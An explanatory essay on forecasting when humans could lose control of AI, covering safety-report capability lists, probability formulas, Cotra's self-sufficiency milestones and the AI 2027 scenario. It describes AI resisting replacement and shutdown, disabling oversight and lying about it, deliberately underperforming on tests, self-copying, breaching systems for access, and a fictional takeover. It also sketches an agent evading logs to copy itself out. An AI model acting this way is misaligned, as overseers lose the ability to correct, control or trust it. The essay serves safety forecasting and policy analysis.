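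Passive loss of control is also a problem for the argument that we should forecast particular capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that can replace people across most of the economy, culture and government, which would take a broad range of capabilities. For this kind of loss, a human-level milestone, such as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, is close to the right thing to forecast. That warning would still come late, since people could lose much of their bargaining power earlier, when AI can do most tasks. A government would also have to track how much of the work people still do and how many of the decisions they still make.

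## The International AI Safety Report's list of capabilities that could undermine control

Passive loss of control might require AI that can replace people almost everywhere, but active loss might require much less. The clearest official account of what active loss would require is in the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its section on loss of control lists seven capabilities that could help AI systems undermine human control, without setting a human-level threshold. It also gives two conditions about how the systems behave and where people use them.

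### Capability, propensity and deployment

The three conditions are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* listed only the first two as main factors and mentioned deployment in a brief note. The newer version therefore gives more weight to the choices of the people who use AI.

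Someone could deliberately give a system a harmful propensity. The 2025 edition points out that one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might hand over control by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. A more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users, which can arise by accident in training. In one experiment, people rated an AI system's summaries under time pressure. The system learned to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, some with fake quotations, because the raters rewarded errors they had missed. In another, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a video game coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

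Neither system resisted its overseers, and it's unclear whether such errors will become more or less serious as AI improves. More capable systems seem more likely to find behaviour that raters reward by mistake, but training on more varied examples usually reduces errors like the one with the coin.

The third condition depends on what Bengio and colleagues call criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI interacts with, such as a power grid. Access covers the channels it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection, and permissions cover what it is allowed to do, such as run code or make payments. A customer service chatbot and an agent that administers cloud servers could use the same model, but only the agent would have a ready way to copy that model to new machines.

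### What each capability would contribute

Official lists of the capabilities that could undermine control keep changing. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has ten, the February 2026 edition has seven, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July, has six.

| Capability | How it could help a system undermine control | Jan 2025 | Feb 2026 | July 2026 |
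|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Carry out long plans without help and work around obstacles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight evasion | Get past monitoring or switch it off | Yes, as "scheming" | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Convince people to grant access or oppose a shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Give overseers false beliefs about what it is doing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theory of mind | Predict what overseers believe and what they will check | Yes | Yes | No |
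| Situational awareness | Recognise tests, and use facts about how people can modify it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replication and adaptation | Survive when people shut down one copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Break through access restrictions and take over machines | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI research | Improve itself or build more capable systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Pay for its own operation | No | No | Yes |
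| General research | Develop technology that overseers aren't prepared for | Yes | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues define these capabilities by what a system observably does. For example, "deception" means producing false beliefs in others and doesn't imply that the system is conscious.

Most of the capabilities would be of little use alone. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers and has a propensity to keep itself running might find an email saying that engineers will replace it on Friday. Situational awareness would let it recognize that the email is about itself. With theory of mind it could predict which changes the engineers would notice, and with oversight evasion it could switch off the log that records file transfers. It would need replication skills to copy itself to a rented server, deception to explain the missing log entries, and agentic capabilities to continue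 the plan when a step failed. The hosting company would still cut it off when the first bill went unpaid, unless the agent could earn money or persuade a sympathetic employee to pay.

Only agentic capabilities, oversight evasion and persuasion are on all three lists. The 2026 edition's table leaves out cyberattacks and AI research, although Bengio and colleagues call it non-exhaustive and discuss both subjects elsewhere. Both belong on any checklist based on the table, because a system good at cyberattacks could obtain access nobody granted, and one good at AI research might develop the other capabilities on the list.

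### What AI could do in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that existing AI systems could not undermine human control, and said that experts agreed. An outside organisation had found that o1, then OpenAI's newest model, had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming. The report added that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI systems becoming capable of undermining control within the next several years.

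A year later, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but still not at levels that would enable loss of control. The evidence was strongest for capabilities that help a system mislead its overseers. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leading models were also starting to recognise reliably when they were being tested.

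The same models were much worse at keeping themselves running without human help. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. They also lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles.

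In July, the 2026 Singapore Consensus repeated the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control. Because it cites that report, it is hardly an independent check, and some of the evidence was well out of date by then. Other passages give more cause for concern, describing existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running and credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The document also says that assessing this risk is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

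Yoshua Bengio judged that OpenAI's agents met all three conditions when they breached Hugging Face that summer. This doesn't contradict the February finding, because people lost control only in a weak sense. AI can meet all three conditions for a smaller loss of control well before it meets them for a permanent one.

### Two shorter lists

Five years earlier, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had described the kind of AI system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously as a threat to humanity. Such a system has three properties:

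- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to represent what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

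AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models nothing beyond the board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan at a user's request isn't planning agentically unless it writes the plan to promote its own objectives.

Carlsmith says that a system could be dangerous without being human-level AI or AGI. His definition of advanced capability still uses a human comparison, but only for tasks that bring power. A system must outperform the best humans at such a task, and unrelated skills such as keeping a musical beat don't count. For readers who want a more precise threshold, Carlsmith prefers machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he doesn't think the threat requires AI that capable. That threshold is nearly the same as the human-level milestone that AI Impacts used in its survey.

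Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the combination of all three dangerous. AI that lacks one of them can still be very useful, such as a general and intelligent system that needs constant supervision, or an intelligent and autonomous one that works in a narrow field. Aguirre wants developers to build such tools and avoid building AI with high levels of all three properties.

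Aguirre objects to "human level" but still measures the three properties against top human capability. In the chapter on definitions in Keep the Future Human, he grades less capable general-purpose AI as "human-competitive" or "expert-competitive". These labels are reasonable, but they show how hard it is to describe degrees of capability without mentioning people.

The lists differ on a system that is excellent at hacking but poor at most other things. It would fall outside Aguirre's danger zone because it lacks generality. It could fit Carlsmith's description if it could also plan and had enough strategic awareness. It might have three of the seven capabilities in the 2026 edition's table, but nobody knows whether three would be enough to undermine control.

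### From conditions to a probability

We can turn the three conditions into a formula for active loss of control. Pick a date, such as the end of 2035, and define:

- C: by that date, some AI system has sufficient capabilities.
- U: a system with those capabilities has a propensity to use them against human control.
- D: people deploy such a system where it has the opportunity, and their safeguards fail to stop it.

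Then the probability of loss of control by that date is

P(L) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(D | C and U)

If M in the earlier milestone formula means reaching "sufficient capabilities", M by definition comes before this kind of loss, and P(L | M) is the product of the last two factors here.

Two imaginary forecasters, Asha and Tom, might fill in the formula as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Asha | Tom |
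|---|---|---|
| Sufficient capabilities by 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| Propensity, given the capabilities | 50% | 5% |
| Opportunity and failed safeguards, given both | 40% | 4% |
| **Loss of control by 2035** | **10%** | **0.1%** |

Asha and Tom agree about when the capabilities will arrive, but Asha thinks the risk is a hundred times greater. Disagreement about the date might change the estimate much less. A third forecaster who shared Asha's other views but gave only a 25% chance of sufficient capabilities by 2035 would put the risk at 5%, half Asha's figure.

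Carlsmith divided the argument for existential catastrophe from AI into six premises and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He gave 65% to the first premise, that building the relevant AI systems would become possible and affordable. Even if he had been certain of that premise, his estimate would have been only about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

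If today's models misbehave in one test out of a thousand, it doesn't follow that P(U | C) is 0.1%. P(U | C) applies to future systems that are capable enough to defeat oversight, and those may also be capable enough to hide their propensities. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home.

The risk also depends on the number of deployments. If each one independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in loss of control, the chance of at least one loss of control in 10,000 deployments would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. But copies of the same model share the same flaws, so their outcomes aren't independent. The chance of losing control of at least one copy could therefore be much lower than 63%, but if that happened, control of many others might be lost too.

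*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, warns against using a single multiplication for every kind of catastrophe, because different kinds have different causes. The formula above doesn't cover passive loss of control. It can also lead people to consider only accidental misalignment when they estimate propensity, although the 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic AI. If Tom had overlooked a 2% chance of this, his total should be about 2.1%, or 21 times his original estimate.

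### Nobody knows which combination is enough

The formula requires a probability for "sufficient capabilities", but Bengio and colleagues report that experts don't agree on which combination or level would suffice. Even if AI simply had or lacked each of the seven capabilities, there would be 127 possible combinations. But each capability comes in degrees, and they may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well. Two experts could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AI had sufficient capabilities, much as people disagreed about whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI. But they could at least say which capability they thought was missing and test for it.

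Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and chose conditions that are closer to necessary. This is sensible for a warning, because people who watch for a necessary condition won't miss the danger. But such a condition can also be met when there is no danger, and a government that has acted on several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

Tests can also miss a capability that a system has. They show only the minimum it can do, because someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it. Models that recognise tests make this problem worse. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Apollo was measuring propensity, but a model that deliberately did badly on a capability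 test would make those results unreliable too.

AI is unlikely to gain every capability on the list at once, so a list lets people respond to the first ones while others are still missing. It also lets forecasters extrapolate progress on the capabilities that lag behind. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task agents can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI would need a little under four years to reach tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. METR's figure of just over three hours, from May 2026, may not be strictly comparable, but starting from it shortens the estimate to about two years.

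The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* considers a future in which AI progresses extremely fast and misaligned systems often appear well behaved. If people waited for the risk to become clear, two years might not be enough to solve the technical problems and build up the ability to test and govern AI.

### Control as a contest

Even if we knew AI's capabilities perfectly, we couldn't tell when people were about to lose control, because the outcome also depends on the people and safeguards that AI would have to defeat. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that better safeguards raise the minimum capability a system needs to undermine control. Some of those safeguards may use AI.

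The Sienickis express this as a capability-control gap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is how capable AI is of doing things with serious consequences at time t. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. But the Sienickis stress that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and that the gap is not a probability of catastrophe. People may still have a safe margin while the gap widens, and a gap that stays the same may already be too large.

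The idea is easier to apply to one danger at a time. Suppose an AI agent would need three hours to copy itself out of a data centre, and the staff would need one hour to notice and disconnect it. The staff have a margin of two hours. A year later, a better agent needs only 30 minutes, but new monitoring software has cut the staff's response time to 20 minutes. They would still disconnect the agent in time, but with a margin of only ten minutes. Without the new software, they would have been half an hour too late.

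This makes the capability definition depend on people again. An AI system that can deceive a tired operator on a night shift may fail against a security team with good software, so "able to evade oversight" means little until we say *whose* oversight. "Human level" also needs us to specify which humans, but the question about oversight is far narrower, because it concerns only whether AI can beat particular people, with particular tools, at a particular job. A company can investigate this by having one team use AI to attack its safeguards while another defends them, and neither team has to assess the AI's other abilities.

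If control is a contest between AI and safeguards, forecasters have to predict the progress of both. Safeguards can lag behind even when both are improving. If a company releases a more capable model every three months but needs six months to develop and test new safeguards, each new model will have safeguards built for an older one, unless the company delays the release. Forecasts of AI capability alone would not account for this lag.

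### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will reach a critical point after which people cannot stay in control. Their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, but the system's power depends on the environment people design for it.

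Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the distinction between capabilities and powers with Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI. It includes capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing good novels, as well as powers that people can grant or withhold, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool and not let it operate without oversight, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to have strong incentives to do so, and think regulators should strengthen those incentives where necessary.

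Much of this is consistent with the International AI Safety Report, whose third condition covers the power people give to AI. In terms of the formula, Narayanan and Kapoor think P(D | C and U) can stay very low even if P(C) approaches 100%. They are right that people have more direct influence over P(D | C and U) than over the other factors. A company can withdraw a permission in minutes, while changing a model's propensities may take months of research and might not work.

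But AI can also gain power that nobody chose to give it. Permissions depend largely on software, and a system good enough at finding software flaws can get around its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A persuasive system might talk an employee into granting it more access. Because some capabilities are ways of getting power, the line between capability and power is less clear than AI Snake Oil suggests.

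Even if most companies supervise their AI closely, a few careless or ideologically motivated people might not. Somebody has already chosen to build agents that earn money for their own upkeep. Bengio and colleagues add that competition may push even responsible companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

Capability also limits what AI can do with whatever power it has. A simple scheduling program with full control of a city's electricity supply might black out the whole city, but engineers could switch it off, because it couldn't anticipate their actions, hide from them or copy itself elsewhere. A system with the same permissions and every capability in the table might keep the engineers out for months. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to prevent anyone from doing so. People can therefore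 use a forecast of capabilities to judge when a badly chosen permission might cause harm that they can't reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be able to speed up its own development without limit, but they say in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong and that early warning systems for this capability are important. They also say that definitions of AGI don't capture this capability, because AI could reach AGI while still far from improving itself in this way, or the reverse. To that extent, their argument against treating AGI as a milestone supports tracking specific capabilities instead.

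## Ajeya Cotra's milestones for AI that no longer needs people

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI's capability separate from the power that people give it, but Ajeya Cotra's replacement for AGI deliberately combines the two. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) proposed forecasting when a population of AI systems, together with the robots, factories and power stations that sustain it, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

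Hardly anyone would say that such a population already exists, so the milestone avoids a dispute like the one over Astra. It also reveals disagreements that the term AGI hides. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. She suspected that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy.

### What AI would have to do for itself

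If everyone died tonight, the first problem for AI would be electricity, because people repair the power stations, cables and cooling systems when they wear out. According to Planned Obsolescence, a self-sufficient population of AIs with hardware like today's would need swarms of robots to maintain and eventually replace its power supply and the buildings that house its chips.

The AI population would also have to grow. At first it might grow through software alone, for example by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. If each copy needed only a quarter of the computing power, the same chips could run four times as many copies. But such improvements run out, and the population would then need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations.

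"Indefinitely" makes the requirement much stricter. Over decades, AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take new science well beyond what people know, and that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines that reproduce like bacteria. AI wouldn't need all this knowledge at the start. An AI population with enough spare parts for five years would qualify if it could learn to make more in that time.

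### Why deployment counts

AI could have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient, because people might keep building and running the power stations themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI, but Cotra's milestone also requires that people have put AI and robots to work throughout the supply chain.

She calls this "a feature rather than a bug". Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to automate, because automation will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a 30-year delay disagrees with her in an important way that a forecast of capabilities alone wouldn't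 show.

Including deployment in the milestone also makes it useful for judging when control could be lost. Active loss of control requires capabilities, opportunity and propensity. Self-sufficient AI would have the capabilities and much of the opportunity, so its propensity would be the main unknown. But the milestone's date then depends on investors, regulators and robot makers, much as the date of AGI does under an economic definition.

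### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI would become independent of people gradually. Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026) describes three stages that AI could pass through in any sector.

Machines reach *adequacy* once removing all the people would cut output by less than 100%, which means the machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly. Farm machinery hasn't reached this milestone, because every tractor and combine harvester would stand idle if nobody were allowed to do farm work. Machines reach *parity* when removing them would cut output by more than removing all the people would. They reach *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. This has happened in chess, where a computer working alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, because the partner adds only cost.

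The invented figures below set a sector's output when people and AI work together at 100 for every stage, though output would presumably grow from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 | 98 | 40 | 138 |
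| Parity | 45 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 115 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 5 | −10 | 95 | 85 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because some output depends on both people and AI. If people alone would produce P% of current output and AI alone would produce A%, then removing people loses 100 − A and removing AI loses 100 − P. The sum is 200 − A − P, which equals 100 only if A and P add up to 100. When people and AI need each other, both produce little alone, so the losses add up to more than 100%. For example, a farm might lose more than 90% of its output without machines and would lose all of it without people.

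AI could reach parity in a sector while still being nearly useless without people. Suppose a farm would produce 8 units without machines, and the machines could produce 9 without people. The machines would have reached parity, even if people and machines together produce far more. AI could therefore reach parity partly because people had forgotten how to work without it. The two outputs are more informative about control when considered separately. Output without people shows how well AI could manage if it escaped its overseers, which matters for active loss of control. For passive loss, the relevant measure is output without AI, which shows how much people would give up by switching it off.

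All three stages depend on what would happen if people or AI disappeared, so they are hard to observe. Cotra says we won't easily know when AI reaches adequacy in research, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. A company could find out more by keeping its staff away from one project for a month, though it would have to accept a month of bad work.

### The six milestones and their dates

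Cotra applies the scale to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers everything physical that goes into making and running AI, from chip factories to power plants. Each sector has three stages, which makes six milestones. The table shows her April medians for the two parity milestones and places the other four in the order she expects. The medians are as quoted in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on software engineering (SWE) and AI timelines.

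| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already | After research supremacy, but before production parity |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

Cotra expects AI to automate research before production because automated research would make production easier to automate. At research parity, millions of AIs would be working to improve AI, compared with thousands of people now. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots and mines, from far less data than current AI needs. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and installing AI in enough places.

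Production adequacy is not quite the same as self-sufficiency. If a fifth of the world's AI chips wore out every year and AI alone could replace only a twentieth, AI would be adequate at production even though the AI population was shrinking.

Redwood Research's essay gives later medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. It warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate the time between milestones. Suppose research parity is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2035, and production parity follows after one, two or five years, also with equal chances. The median for research parity is 2030 and the median delay is two years, but the median of the nine possible dates for production parity is 2033, three years after 2030. The difference between medians overstates the usual delay because a long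 wait at either step pushes the final date back. People would therefore probably get less than the two and a half years between Cotra's medians.

Cotra's forecast dates for the research milestones may already be too late. In August, she checked ten forecasts she had made in January, and reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching milestones of this kind 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't automatically bring forward her dates for more extreme milestones, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. For example, several AI systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none was anywhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

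By November, METR had measured a large acceleration at Anthropic, and Cotra (2026) took this very seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In response to the same evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by the end of 2027 AI would probably be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. This milestone is slightly stricter than research parity, and the forecast date is about three years earlier than Cotra's April median.

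### Ten years or fifty

Faster research matters less to anyone who thinks the physical world will be the bottleneck. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra again puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at over 50%. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

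Lee relies mainly on the history of robotics. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's delivery robots, simple wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but although the company has grown a lot, they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars work too, but will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee thinks a humanoid robot good enough to replace people is much further off, because human hands are very sensitive and precise, and because a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor fails every week, while a human body can work for decades with little maintenance.

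Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them a year. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots were doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but said that the time needed to make robots reliable is not.

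Much depends on when the doubling starts. As a rough calculation, if factories made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. Cotra thinks that AI would need millions of robots, which this schedule reaches within her ten years. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, and doesn't think the schedule has started. Epoch AI partly supports him. It says that most buyers of humanoid robots want them for research or marketing, and that fast doubling is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. But it also says that the trend is some evidence, since humanoids are growing faster than many products did at this stage.

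They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because chip production can't keep up with demand and automating it would be profitable. She adds that future AI may learn fast enough to work things out from textbooks and experiments. Her first reply is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of more ordinary suppliers whose work nobody is in a hurry to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work along with many other kinds at once, as language models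 did with coding, essays and conversation.

Finally, Cotra thinks AI might not need humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, without needing most of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. This path is highly speculative, but it may account for a good part of the gap between their forecasts, because evidence about robot hardware, such as motors and elbows, has little bearing on whether it is feasible.

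Lee's caution about the physical world seems well founded, and ten years looks fast for mines, power stations and chip factories to run without any people. But his examples come from a period when AI contributed little to robotics research, and that is changing. Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, fall between the two. His median for full automation is 2040, and he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed next year, as Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

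### Taking control while still needing people

Cotra chose this milestone with AI takeover in mind. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would shut down soon afterwards, so if they want to survive, they must reach the milestone first. The argument doesn't cover AI that is indifferent to its own survival or misjudges how much it needs people, or a person who uses AI to make a catastrophic weapon.

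The self-sufficient AI milestone also doesn't cover AI that takes control and leaves people alive. Cotra grants in Planned Obsolescence that AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work, and that it could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs. She says we certainly shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. In the Asterisk debate, she calls self-sufficient AI "a pretty late milestone".

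People have less power over an AI that needs them than it might seem. Suppose an AI system had escaped its developers' control and needed ten million people to keep its power stations and chip factories running. Those people could stop it by refusing to work, but only if they knew about the problem and acted together. Most would be doing the same jobs as before for the same wages, and some might not know anything had changed. Control could be lost in the strict sense while AI was still far from self-sufficient.

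Lee's median of 50 years is therefore much less reassuring about control than it sounds. He told Cotra that AI could in theory run an entire society, making all the high-level decisions while people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but he thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. He also wouldn't be surprised if AI had the *cognitive* abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. He and Cotra disagree largely about robots, and AI may not need many robots to take control.

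Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the danger could come much sooner. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that, unless AI development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, control could be lost years before robots can run a mine without human help.

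Production supremacy, at the other end of Cotra's scale, is very closely linked to loss of control. By then, she expects AI and robots to be so good at physical tasks that people would only get in the way, and every country to depend on a fully automated military. She writes that AIs could then trivially take over "if they wanted to". Loss of control would still depend on AI's propensity to take over, but if people had misjudged that propensity, they would have no means of resisting, and it would be far too late to start preparing.

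### Counting the people AI still needs

AI self-sufficiency is more useful as the endpoint of a scale for measuring progress than as a warning sign. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and estimate how many people it takes to sustain the current AI population. She guesses tens of millions. Researchers could then publish the number every year and track how fast it falls.

If the number of people AI needs started at 10 million and halved every year, it would be about 10,000 after ten years, and governments would have had ten annual readings by then. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal for takeover whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. An AI system can't easily coerce a million people in secret, but it might find a few hundred who would help willingly or could be forced to.

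Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and pay someone to do the rest, and those leftover tasks are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for an hour a month still needs that person to live nearby. The number might fall quickly at first and then stay in the millions for decades. He regards humanoid robots as the early warning sign, because they could take over the leftover tasks that specialised machines can't do. Cotra would watch how quickly robotic hands improve and how much of the supply chain robots of any kind take over.

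Cotra also points out that a current model trying to take over would be trying to become less dependent on people, and that its overseers could watch for signs of this. An agent that rents its own servers, earns money to pay for them or recruits people to act for it has taken a small step in that direction. Overseers could spot such steps long before AI could do without people, unless the agent had learned to hide them.

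## The automation of AI research as the milestone to watch

People could lose control of AI long before it became self-sufficient, so self-sufficiency would be a late warning. Many forecasters watch for an earlier milestone, AI that can do AI research. Such a system could help build a better one, which could do even better research, and every other dangerous capability might then arrive sooner.

Automating AI research matters for control mainly because it could leave less time to prepare. Suppose that at the old pace of progress, two years would separate the first AI systems that try to mislead their overseers from the first that reliably succeed. Researchers would have two years to improve their monitoring, and a parliament might have just enough time to pass a law. If AI doubled the pace of progress, they would have one year, and at ten times the old pace they would have about ten weeks.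 AI could speed up research on monitoring too, but it would speed up lawmaking much less.

People would also be handing over the work in which they are most likely to notice a problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. They can hardly be reading all of it as carefully as before. Anthropic says that AI fully capable of building its own successor is not inevitable but might increase the risk of people losing control.

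### From automated coding to takeover in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

In the scenario "AI 2027", a company called OpenBrain has an AI system early in 2027 that writes code better than any person, and the company runs many thousands of copies of it. Algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run experiments and aren't yet as good at choosing experiments as they are at coding. By autumn a new system, Agent-4, is better than any person at choosing experiments too, algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, and the human staff can no longer keep up with the work.

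In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain trains an AI, Agent-4, mainly to succeed at its tasks, and Agent-4 develops goals the company didn't intend. When OpenBrain has it help build its successor, Agent-4 plans to make the successor loyal to itself. Researchers find evidence of this, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, the company's best researcher, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it. Officials come to trust the successor and give it increasing influence over the economy and the armed forces, and once it no longer needs people, it kills them. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers build systems whose reasoning they can read, and people keep control.

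Automated research alone doesn't cause the takeover in this story. Agent-4 also has the propensity to undermine its overseers, and the committee gives it the opportunity. The automation mainly speeds everything up, so the committee has weeks to make a decision that might otherwise have taken years. The story is very detailed, and a long chain of events is less likely than any single event in it. But the general route doesn't require AI that matches people at everything, only AI that is very good at research, has the wrong goals and helps to train its successor.

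### The model behind the dates

The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025. The new model starts from trends in computing power, human research labour and AI's performance on coding tasks. It also includes feedback from AI itself, because progress speeds up as AI does more of the work. These are its main milestones, in the order the modellers generally expect:

| Milestone | What AI has to be able to do |
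|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Code so well that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do research so well that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

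Once AI can do the coding, the next obstacle to automating AI research is research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, selecting experiments and learning from the results. When AI has better taste than the best human researchers, the pace of progress depends on how much each improvement helps AI choose better experiments, and how much harder good ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

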